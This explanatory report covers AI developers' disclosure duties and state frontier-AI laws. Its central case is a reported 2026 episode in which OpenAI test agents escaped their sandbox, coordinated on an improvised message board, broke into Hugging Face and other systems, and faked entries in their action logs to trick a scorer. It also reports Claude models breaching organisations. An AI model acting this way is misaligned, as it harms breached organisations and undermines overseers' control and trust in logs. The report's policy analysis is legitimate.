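# Disclosure duties for AI developers' records of customer use and internal tests, and whether oversight depends on leaks

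## What AI developers record and how outsiders can learn of it

AI developers, the companies that train and sell artificial-intelligence models, keep large private records of what their models did in internal tests and of who has used the models since, and how. A disclosure duty is a legal obligation to give some of this material to a public authority or to publish it. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have placed such duties on frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. These duties are recent and partial, and outsiders have learned much of what they know from company blog posts, complaints by organisations that an accident harmed, and conversations between insiders and reporters. Those conversations are an awkward basis for oversight because nobody can schedule them. How heavily oversight relies on them depends on what the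 records contain and who else can get access to them.

### Test records and use records

Test records are evaluation results, logs of what models did during tests, and the risk assessments that staff write from both. In an evaluation, a model attempts a set task, often inside a closed-off computer environment, while software saves its steps as a transcript. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, reviewed the transcripts of its cybersecurity evaluations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a Claude model had three times reached the internet from, or while working with, another company's test environment, and had then broken into the real systems of three organisations. The review covered 141,006 runs, of which six made up the three incidents, according to company figures that the programmer Willison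 (2026) quoted on his blog. The earliest dated from April, so the evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about three months, apparently unread.

Use records are the contracts, account and billing data, usage logs and misuse flags that show who uses a model and how. In February 2026 Anthropic used its records to accuse three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Distillation is a normal technique, but Anthropic complained that these rivals had applied it to Claude through fake accounts, against its terms. A single prompt from such a campaign can look harmless, and the pattern emerges only when tens of thousands of variants arrive through hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports over 16 million exchanges through roughly 24,000 accounts.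 The company attributed the campaigns using internet addresses, request metadata and other technical traces, and in DeepSeek's case it traced the activity to particular researchers. Anthropic says that industry partners saw some of the same actors on their own platforms, but it published its conclusions without the logs, so ordinary readers cannot check the attribution.

Customer content, meaning what a customer puts into a service and gets out of it, is usually the most sensitive part of a use record. The contract, invoices and account details are the supplier's own business records, and the supplier may still have them after deleting every prompt. A good argument for keeping the content private does not necessarily justify concealing that a particular customer bought a particular model.

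### Why use records are scattered

Developers hold most test records but often lack records of use, because many customers never deal with the developer. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, sells access to Claude and other companies' models through its Bedrock service. As a general rule, according to AWS's *Data protection*, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer sees no logs, prompts or answers. AWS may give the developer summary figures from its automatic filters for harmful content, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. Microsoft likewise promises customers who use OpenAI's models on its Azure cloud that OpenAI cannot see their prompts and outputs. It also lets approved customers switch off the storage that Microsoft's own human reviewers would use to investigate abuse.

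The arrangements also change quickly, so an investigator would need to know the month as well as the model. In June 2026 AWS's *Data retention* listed an exception for two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Customers who wanted to use them had to let AWS share their prompts and the models' answers with Anthropic, which could keep this data for up to 30 days. By late 2026 Anthropic's *API and data retention* stated that data retained on Bedrock stays within the cloud provider's environment.

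Contractors can also stand between a developer and the people using its model. Anthropic's partner Palantir, a software company with extensive Pentagon contracts, can build Claude into its own products. The press reported that the US military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported that the military accessed it through Palantir, according to SAN's *Pentagon used Anthropic AI in Maduro raid as contract faces review*, but Axios could not establish whether the partnership was involved (*Pentagon's use of Claude during Maduro raid sparks Anthropic feud*, 2026). When customers go through unauthorised resellers, the developer may not even know that its records are incomplete. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once, with distillation traffic mixed into unrelated customers'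 requests. Tom's Hardware reported that some of these resellers collect their users' prompts and outputs to sell as training data, so a reseller may have the fullest record of who asked what.

Even when a customer buys directly from the developer, the developer may not keep the text for long. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company by default deletes inputs and outputs sent through its API, the interface other software uses to call a model, within 30 days, with exceptions for enforcing its policies and complying with the law. Some business customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the developer does not store prompts or answers after it replies. Even then, Anthropic keeps the results of its automatic safety checks, so a record that a text was flagged can remain after the text itself is gone.

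In 2026, with Claude Fable 5, Anthropic began to require that customer data be retained for at least 30 days on every platform. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* repeats the company's reasoning that serious misuse can spread over many sessions and accounts, and that nobody can correlate data that has been deleted. In August OpenAI offered an alternative, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's requirement. Under the scheme in OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), the content stays in storage that the customer controls, or under encryption keys that only the customer has. Automated systems look for patterns across interactions, and OpenAI's staff learn only the category and severity of an alert. Anthropic moved in the same direction in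 September with a design that sends flags to the customer's staff and lets customers keep the monitoring logs in their own cloud accounts, where, as The Stack noted, their own retention policies apply.

This clearly benefits privacy. It works well when a thief has stolen a bank's login details, because the bank wants to know. It works much less well when the customer itself is misusing the model, because the customer then holds the detailed evidence and has the most reason to get rid of it.

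### Four duties that "transparency" runs together

A law can require a company to create a record, for example by running a test or logging an activity. It can also require the company to keep the record for a set time, give it to an authority routinely or on request, or publish it. People who call for transparency often mean all four requirements, but a legislature can impose any one without the others.

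Anthropic could search 141,006 runs in July because it had both made the transcripts and kept them. A duty to report incidents would have achieved little if it had deleted them in May. Under zero data retention, a computer processes the exchange but no text survives for anyone to demand. A duty to report can also lead a developer to keep records. US law requires providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI retains images flagged as such for review and reporting, even for its zero-retention customers. Some American states now require developers to give authorities confidential summaries of internal risk. These are sealed records, which an authority or a court holds and the public may not see.

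The best measure of what companies publish when little compels them is a yearly scoring exercise by university researchers. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 developers an average of about 40 points out of 100, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Some of the fall from 2024 is probably due to the team rewriting its criteria and scoring Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, but some companies had also stopped disclosing things they used to disclose. Developers tend to publish evaluation results, though with too little about method for anyone to reproduce them. Data on how people use the models, and with what effect, is among the material they disclose least.

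### Reasons for secrecy and reasons for access

Developers have legitimate reasons to withhold information. Their customers include banks, hospitals and law firms, many of which must follow rules on who may see privileged legal papers, health data or drug-safety reports. Disclosure could also expose trade secrets. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, point out that figures on how a company divides its computing power could reveal its research strategy or alert competitors to a new model long before release. They also take seriously the objection that a detailed account of how a company monitors its models would help anyone trying to evade the monitoring, possibly including a misaligned model (one that pursues goals its developer did not intend).

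Embarrassment is a weaker excuse, but legislators would have to account for it, because a company that must publish whatever it finds has a reason not to look too closely. Charnock and colleagues raise this worry about internal governance, and it applies at least as well to searching old test transcripts. Unless companies also had a duty to test, a duty to publish would reward those that never checked.

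People outside AI developers bear some of the risk. The State of AI reported that, by Anthropic's account, two of the three organisations that Claude broke into had not noticed. An organisation cannot repair the damage from an intrusion it does not know about. Outsiders also find faults that insiders miss. Charnock and colleagues cite a researcher at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, who spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses.

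Disclosure is most needed when a company uses a model internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) observes that outsiders can learn about a publicly sold model regardless of what its developer discloses, because users complain about it, researchers test it, and journalists write about it. A model used only by employees gets none of this outside scrutiny, and it may be helping to build the next public model.

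Customer privacy is a reason not to keep content at all. Trade secrecy and security are mainly reasons not to publish the records, and weaker reasons not to show them to a regulator, though Kwon and Casper concede that a regulator can suffer a breach or fall under public-records laws.

### Seven routes out, and a test

A fact in a developer's records can reach outsiders in seven ways.

- Voluntary publication, where the developer decides to tell. It also decides what to leave out. OpenAI published a technical report in August 2026 on how models it was testing had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that there were things the company still had not disclosed.
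- A mandatory report, which the law requires the developer to file without anyone asking for it.
- Compelled production, where a regulator, prosecutor or court orders the company to hand records over. Somebody must first know what to ask for and whom to ask, which Kwon and Casper regard as the main weakness of such powers over internal use.
- Discovery by a victim. Hugging Face had reported an intrusion the week before OpenAI said, on 21 July, that its models had caused it, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation*.
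- An outside assessor, an independent organisation that examines models or records on terms it has agreed with the developer. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's own tests, an episode that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also covers.
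- A whistleblower report, which goes through a channel that the law protects.
- A leak, an unauthorised release of inside information, usually to the press.

Whistleblower reports and leaks both begin with a person who decides to speak, but they go to different recipients, though newspapers often use the words interchangeably. A whistleblower goes to a recipient that the law recognises, such as a regulator or an internal reporting line, and gains some protection against retaliation, but the public may never hear of the report. A leaker goes to a reporter, usually without that protection, and the public hears quickly but in a form that is hard to check. The Venezuela story is typical of leaks. Two unnamed sources told Axios that the military had used Claude during the raid itself, but Axios could not confirm what the model had done there, and Anthropic did not comment on any specific operation.

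A regulator cannot rely on either. Kwon and Casper note that an insider has to recognise a problem, understand that it matters to a regulator, and accept a risk to their career even where the law offers protection. So the test for each case is whether, and when, the fact would have come out if no insider had spoken. Insiders have to include people working for contractors and customers as well as the developer's staff, since the sources for the Venezuela story could have worked for any of them. The date matters because a disclosure is much less useful after the damage is done or the model has gone on sale. The test can only be applied to facts that did come out, so any tally of cases will probably make the system look better than it is.

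As far as the public accounts show, Anthropic's three incidents came to light without a leak from an insider. The company searched its transcripts because OpenAI had just disclosed the Hugging Face breach, and it published its findings about three months after the earliest break-in. But most of the organisations that Claude entered had noticed nothing, and OpenAI's disclosure had followed a report by the victim. If that victim had not noticed the breach, it is hard to see what would have led Anthropic to go back to its April transcripts that summer.

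## OpenAI's test models and the Hugging Face breach of 2026

Hugging Face noticed the breach and told the public before OpenAI had worked out that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), posted on 16 July, describes an intruder that spent a weekend moving through the company's servers and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face could tell from a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions that an autonomous AI system had carried out the whole attack, but it did not know which model or who was running it. It reported the break-in to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens.

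OpenAI's test records showed who the intruders were. On 21 July OpenAI announced that they were its own models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers could already use, and a more capable research model that it had never released. The company had been measuring how well the models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests and put the models in a test environment that was supposed to keep them off the open internet.

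### What OpenAI's staff saw, and when

The trouble had started two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August. The company was running large numbers of agents, which are copies of a model that each work on a task alone using software tools. Most of them should have had no contact with one another. On 12 May, during a training run, one agent left a note for others in a shared software system. On 26 May an agent reached the internet. An internal team saw both kinds of behaviour in late May, but the leaders who handled the next sign of trouble did not know that the agents had improvised a message board.

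The next sign was an outage on 4 July, when the agents were so active that the shared system stopped working. OpenAI opened a security incident the following day. Its engineers closed some of the gaps the agents had used and rebuilt the system, which unintentionally erased the messages. The hacking tests then resumed. By 8 July the agents had a new message board, and between 10 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which shut them out on the 13th. Agents also moved deeper into OpenAI's own research network until an alarm went off on 19 July. A day later, staff connected the activity to the attack that Hugging Face had described.

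The public might still have learned of the attack if Hugging Face had missed it. The alarm of 19 July concerned OpenAI's own network, so the company would probably have found the agents' activity anyway. It was also disclosing some bad news voluntarily. The day before it named its models as the intruders, it disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. But OpenAI had not published the May activity, which some of its staff had known about for about eight weeks. And by 20 July, Hugging Face had already reported the break-in to law enforcement, so silence would have meant withholding who was responsible. A company that finds such activity in its logs when nobody has complained is under much less pressure to disclose it.

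The details came out slowly. Fortune (2026) reported that on 24 July AI executives were demanding more information and OpenAI promised a technical report without giving a date. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had dodged journalists' questions the day before. When Hugging Face published a 23-page report, which Fortune described, OpenAI added seven points to its own statement. In one, OpenAI disclosed that the models had also used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. At the Black Hat security conference on 5 August, OpenAI described the message board. It published its full report, which was 37 pages long according to Fortune, on 26 August. Its admission about what staff had seen in late May came in the accompanying post, three months after the event.

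All of these disclosures were voluntary and prompted by a victim's discovery of the breach. California requires companies that suffer a data breach to disclose it, as KQED pointed out, but no law in force required OpenAI to tell the public that its models had caused one.

### Whether the breach was a "critical safety incident"

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, separately governed OpenAI's duty to tell the state. The law has applied since January 2026 and requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act has the same 24-hour rule, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance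 Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Its ordinary deadline is 72 hours, but the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that California, New York and Illinois define the term identically. They compared the breach with the definition within days of OpenAI's announcement. It has four categories, which appear in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute:

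1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that a model learns in training), alters them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results. Nobody suffered any injury in the Hugging Face breach.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and does harm. The statute reserves this term for a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property, for example through a cyberattack that no human is supervising. The breach was the right kind of event, but the damage was far too small.
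3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury. On any ordinary reading OpenAI did lose control of its agents for several days, but again there was no injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

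Only the fourth category could apply, and Arnold and Llerena thought it uncertain on every point. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but in July nobody outside the company could say whether they had tried to hide that. They may just have used every means available to finish a task.

KQED reported that the law's exception for evaluations expressly covers the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports their reading, because it covers only evaluations designed to bring out this particular deceptive behaviour. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking on set tasks in a closed environment. As far as anyone knows, it had not planned for its models to deceive it or to attack a real company.

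They considered the last condition, materially increased catastrophic risk, the hardest to meet. An agent that can hack by itself is more dangerous than one that cannot, but almost any more capable model is also more dangerous than its predecessor. This breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far short of mass casualties. However, OpenAI later called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and for the world, which would make it awkward for the company to argue that the incident showed no increase in risk.

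On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a California Assembly hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. Sixteen days later, outside investigators reported that agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and that about 7% of the transcripts they examined contained some faked entries. This evidence is directly relevant to the fourth category but does not settle whether it applies. The agents' written reasoning suggests that they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and the statute leaves open whether that counts as subverting the developer's monitoring. Still, the best public evidence on this point came after the state had announced its view, and it came because OpenAI had chosen to let the investigators in. Arnold and Llerena had objected in July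 that a law should not require anyone to have this sort of information before a report is due, because reporting is supposed to produce it.

The Office of Emergency Services defended the narrow duty. A spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". The argument has some merit, because a small state office could easily miss a serious incident among many harmless ones. Employees and press reports have since put the number of incidents under investigation at the leading developers in the tens of thousands, most of them harmless. The argument is weaker as a defence of leaving out this breach, which harmed an outside company and involved AI-enabled hacking and loss of control. Those are two of the three dangers that the legislature named in the law's opening findings; the third is biological attacks.

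The governor's office added that the state had designed SB 53 to be updated. The law provides for a yearly review, starting by January 2027, of the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review does not cover the definition of "critical safety incident", so the legislature would have to reconsider that on its own initiative. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that the thresholds left "gaping holes" in what the state could learn, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). She also said it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED in July that he still thought the law was strong. He later told Mission Local that an earlier bill of his,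 which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach.

The public would have learned little from a report to the state in any case. Such a report must give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The law exempts these reports from public-records requests, and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027. If the deadline ran from 20 July, OpenAI would have had until 4 August to file, and by then it had already published more detail on its website than the law requires.

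An earlier report could have been more useful. If the definition had covered what OpenAI's internal team saw in late May, the 15-day deadline would have fallen around mid-June, about a month before the agents reached Hugging Face. The company would at least have had to write down what had happened and send it to an official. Arnold and Llerena want a broader duty partly so that governments learn of such signs before anyone is harmed.

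### What the outside investigators agreed not to ask

The investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the terms of their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days at its offices. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, roughly 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board.

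OpenAI chose the period under investigation, the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the data came from 7 July or later. The investigation left out the message boards of May and June and the days after 13 July, when agents were still inside OpenAI's own network.

The investigators had seven questions. Six concerned the models involved, their instructions, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed anything and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed. Everything else was outside the investigators' scope, including how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security compromise had gone, and whether the company's inquiry and repairs were adequate. They also did not examine whether the breach was part of a wider pattern or how the behaviour had arisen in training.

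At the August hearing, John Lindsay, who works on security at OpenAI, said that the company was not there "to mark our own homework". That was fair about the models' behaviour, but the main public account of the company's behaviour is still OpenAI's own report. The security firm CrowdStrike did help OpenAI check what had happened on the networks. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the outside report was good but barely covered OpenAI's organisational failures. He thought it was still unclear what the company knew and when.

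Within these limits, Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents had used the main message board during the period, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The unreleased model accounted for roughly 95% of the agents involved. Many had received tasks that could not be solved in the permitted way and began looking for ways to cheat. Some wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined in anyway.

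The investigators also corrected OpenAI's first explanation. In July the company had reported that the models were after the answers to the test. After reading the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring worked so that they could trick it. The agents had in mind a scorer that checked how they obtained their answers, but OpenAI's scorer did not do this. This supports the use of outside assessors. A company's honest summary can still get the motive wrong, and this mistake came to light because people outside the company had the raw logs.

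OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. The investigators mark some cuts, including one about how the unreleased model was trained and used, and state that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions.

The state of the logs was a bigger problem. The rebuild in early July had erased the earlier message board, and most of the transcripts lacked some of the agent's activity. The first batch, about 285 transcripts, came from a search OpenAI had run for signs of intrusion. The investigators got a much fuller set on their last visit, and a check of 100 randomly chosen messages suggested that they then had a little over 90% of the activity on the board. The faked entries they found were small, obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out better forgeries.

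The logs were also far too long for three people to read. They handed most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its work, but they admit they might not have caught any. An official who demands the same logs later will face the same gaps and will probably also need an AI to read them.

### Other incidents that surfaced afterwards

Once the breach was public, other developers searched their own records. This prompted Anthropic's review, which found that Claude had broken into three organisations. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told the August hearing that Claude had not escaped from anything. An outside company running the tests had left an internet connection open, although the instructions to Claude stated that there was none. She added that one of the models involved was not a frontier model. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents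 with such models but does not require it, so that incident would have fallen outside the duty however much damage it had done. Mission Local reports that Meta has also publicised a case of its agents acting without authorisation.

Other incidents reached the public through the press or the victim. Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May in which agents hijacked a German website. Mission Local, which relays the story, does not say whether Reuters learned of it from an insider or from someone affected. Google confirmed a report that its Gemini models had broken into three companies earlier in the year, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* in Tom's Hardware.

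In late September Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed that OpenAI's agents had breached a government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and accessed public and non-public files. OpenAI took 84 days to notify the agency that runs the portal, Tom's Hardware reported. The 15-day reporting deadline in California's SB 53 runs only from discovery, so it matters how much of the delay came before OpenAI knew of the breach. Either way, the law would not have helped the Australians, because it requires reports to public authorities in the circumstances it defines and contains no general duty to tell an organisation that a model has broken into its systems.

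The day after Albanese spoke, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the US Census Bureau. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* more mildly describes the agents as interacting with the sites in unexpected ways, and reports that the disclosure followed OpenAI's review of its models' behaviour. The same day, OpenAI confirmed 53 cases in which user-supplied images had ended up on image-hosting sites. The users had not opted out of having their data used for training.

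OpenAI's monitoring had improved by then. On 20 September, another research model got past its network restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. The company's system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand. OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models, and a spokesperson discussed the pause with Axios. An outsider could hardly have discovered this incident, since nobody outside the company had suffered a break-in or had reason to complain.

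### Congress, the states and the subpoena

Members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI, but Mission Local reported in September that they had received little. Individual members can ask a company for documents, but only a committee or a full chamber can compel the company to produce them.

State prosecutors have stronger powers. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the breach in September. At the end of that month, his office served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information. This was the first publicly known step towards forcing the company to hand over information in the case, and it came ten weeks after OpenAI named its own models.

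*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, describes a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models, but does not list the records the office wants. Bonta said he was committed to determining whether developers should be held legally accountable. As well as serving the subpoena, his office asked anyone with information about this or similar incidents to get in touch.

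The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, is also conducting an industry-wide inquiry that includes OpenAI and Anthropic, a senior official told Reuters. In *California AG Bonta issues subpoena to OpenAI over AI cybersecurity risks*, Singh calls it the first official American enforcement action to look into rogue AI agents. Iowa's attorney general is leading a coalition of 15 states seeking information from OpenAI about the breach.

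At the start of October the California inquiry was still open, and OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing the information. Bonta's office is not bound by the dates or the list of questions that METR and Redwood accepted. It can ask what the internal team wrote down in late May and who read it, if OpenAI kept those messages. The answers will go to the investigators, and the public may not see them unless the state brings a case or publishes its findings.

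## California, New York and Illinois: confidential summaries of internal risk

California's attorney general had to subpoena OpenAI partly because the state read SB 53 as not requiring a report of the Hugging Face breach. But the law does require large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services an internal-use summary every few months, even when nothing has gone wrong. This is a confidential account of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses inside the company. New York and Illinois have copied the idea. Kwon and Casper, who compared American and European rules, found the California and New York laws the most explicit about internal use.

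### From the developer to a state office

When a developer assesses the risks of letting its own engineers use a new model before customers can buy it, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a summary of that assessment only if both the model and the company are large enough. The model must be a frontier model, meaning one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. The company and its affiliates must have had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

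The law leaves the method of assessment to the developer. The developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight, and must then follow it. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, the framework must also explain why the developer believes its precautions are adequate. The duty to assess therefore comes largely from the developer's own framework. The summary must cover "any assessment" of this kind, so if the framework does not require one in a given quarter and nobody writes one, the developer has nothing to summarise.

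The law lists four items that an incident report must contain but none for the summary. The developer does not have to attach test results, logs or an explanation of its methods. A single page stating that staff had assessed the risk and found it low might be enough. However, the law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

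The summary is due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and gives Cal OES in writing. Cal OES does not have to agree to it. Developers now file through a secure portal on the Cal OES page *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*, which the public can also use to report incidents. Before the official system was ready, Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* told company lawyers to use the contact details on the office's website.

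The office must restrict each summary to staff with a specific need to know. SB 53 also exempts these summaries from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot get one through a public records request. The state constitution requires the legislature to justify such an exemption, and the bill's justification is that the information could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason to withhold a description of how a model evaded its monitors, but not the number of companies that have filed. Nothing in the law expressly stops the office from publishing that number.

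Other officials may not see the summary either. Kwon and Casper write that California can pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the clause they cite covers only reports of critical safety incidents and reports from employees. The anonymised yearly report that the office must produce doesn't cover internal-use summaries either. Only the attorney general can sue over a missing or misleading summary, yet the law does not provide for his office to receive one. He could probably subpoena it from the developer if he had a reason to ask.

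SB 53 also does little to preserve the evidence behind the summary. A developer that redacts a document it must publish has to keep the unredacted version for five years. This rule does not cover the summary, which is not published, and the law sets no period for keeping the underlying assessment or the logs it relied on.

### What the developer must publish

The framework is the main public document and must cover ten topics, including how the company sets risk thresholds, uses outside evaluators, protects unreleased models from theft and responds to incidents. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days.

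Every frontier developer must issue a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, giving basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and any general restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and describe how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in the system card, the document they usually publish with a model to describe its tests and safeguards.

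California requires a transparency report only when a developer releases a model to a third party, and giving a model to an outsider mainly for testing does not count as release. The unreleased model in the Hugging Face breach therefore needed no report, though OpenAI was running many copies of it. The only regular document California could have expected about such a model was a confidential summary.

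Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of material removed and the reason, as far as they can without revealing it. Only large developers can be penalized for failing to publish or send a required document or for breaking their own framework, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. A company with a frontier model and revenue of $400 million must report critical safety incidents, but it faces no penalty under this clause if it fails to.

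### What California removed

The final amendments weakened the bill. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (September 2025) lists the changes supporters accepted to meet opponents' concerns. An earlier version would have required developers to publish risk assessments for models they used internally. The final version replaced this with the confidential summaries. The amendments also removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for a large developer from $100 million to $500 million. They dropped a proposal to let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers the law covers.

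The amendments also narrowed the definitions of some kinds of critical safety incident to cover only those that cause actual harm, which mattered a great deal when OpenAI lost control of agents that injured nobody. The loss of the audits has had no effect yet, since none would have taken place before 2030. Dropping publication immediately prevented outsiders from reading, even with redactions, what developers thought their internal models might do.

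Anthropic supported the bill. Two technology industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, opposed it, and the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade associations wanted further amendments. The committee called the result "very light-touch". In 2024, eight of California's members of Congress had taken the unusual step of intervening over Scott Wiener's broader bill, which the governor then vetoed. Wiener says the governor should have accepted that earlier version, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). California returned to auditing in 2026 with bills such as SB 813, which proposed a state commission on AI safety standards (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 813 (McNerney)*, 2026).

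### New York and Illinois

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, she had complained that the bill imposed broad duties without enough detail. The amendments of March 2026 replaced most of the text with language from California's law. The two states' frameworks and transparency reports are now nearly identical. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes them as identical, but a New York framework must describe "in detail" how a developer "handles" each topic, while California requires only a description of how it "approaches" them. A developer could find it harder to satisfy New York with generalities.

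The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also gives officials broader powers than California's law does. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the summaries. It must approve any schedule other than a quarterly one, and it may share summaries with other government bodies, including the state attorney general. It can also write rules, and may consider requiring further reporting or publication if that would help safety and transparency. New York could therefore require more than a summary without new legislation. California's office can make rules only to recognise federal incident-reporting standards.

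New York's secrecy clause exempts internal-use reports from public-records requests, but it refers to them as reports under section 1421, which deals with published documents. The duty to send summaries is in section 1422. The drafters most likely copied California's clause after moving the duty. A court would probably read the exemption as the legislature meant it, though someone may argue otherwise.

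Illinois went further on audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and most of it takes effect in January 2027, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm. The requirements for published frameworks and audits start in January 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets no later date for the summaries, so the state will apparently receive them for a year before it requires the frameworks that explain how companies assess the risk.

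| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Schedule other than quarterly | Developer decides | Office must agree | Agency must agree |
| Express power to send summaries to other agencies | No | Yes | No |
| Registration of large developers | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
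| Independent audits | None | None | Yearly from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

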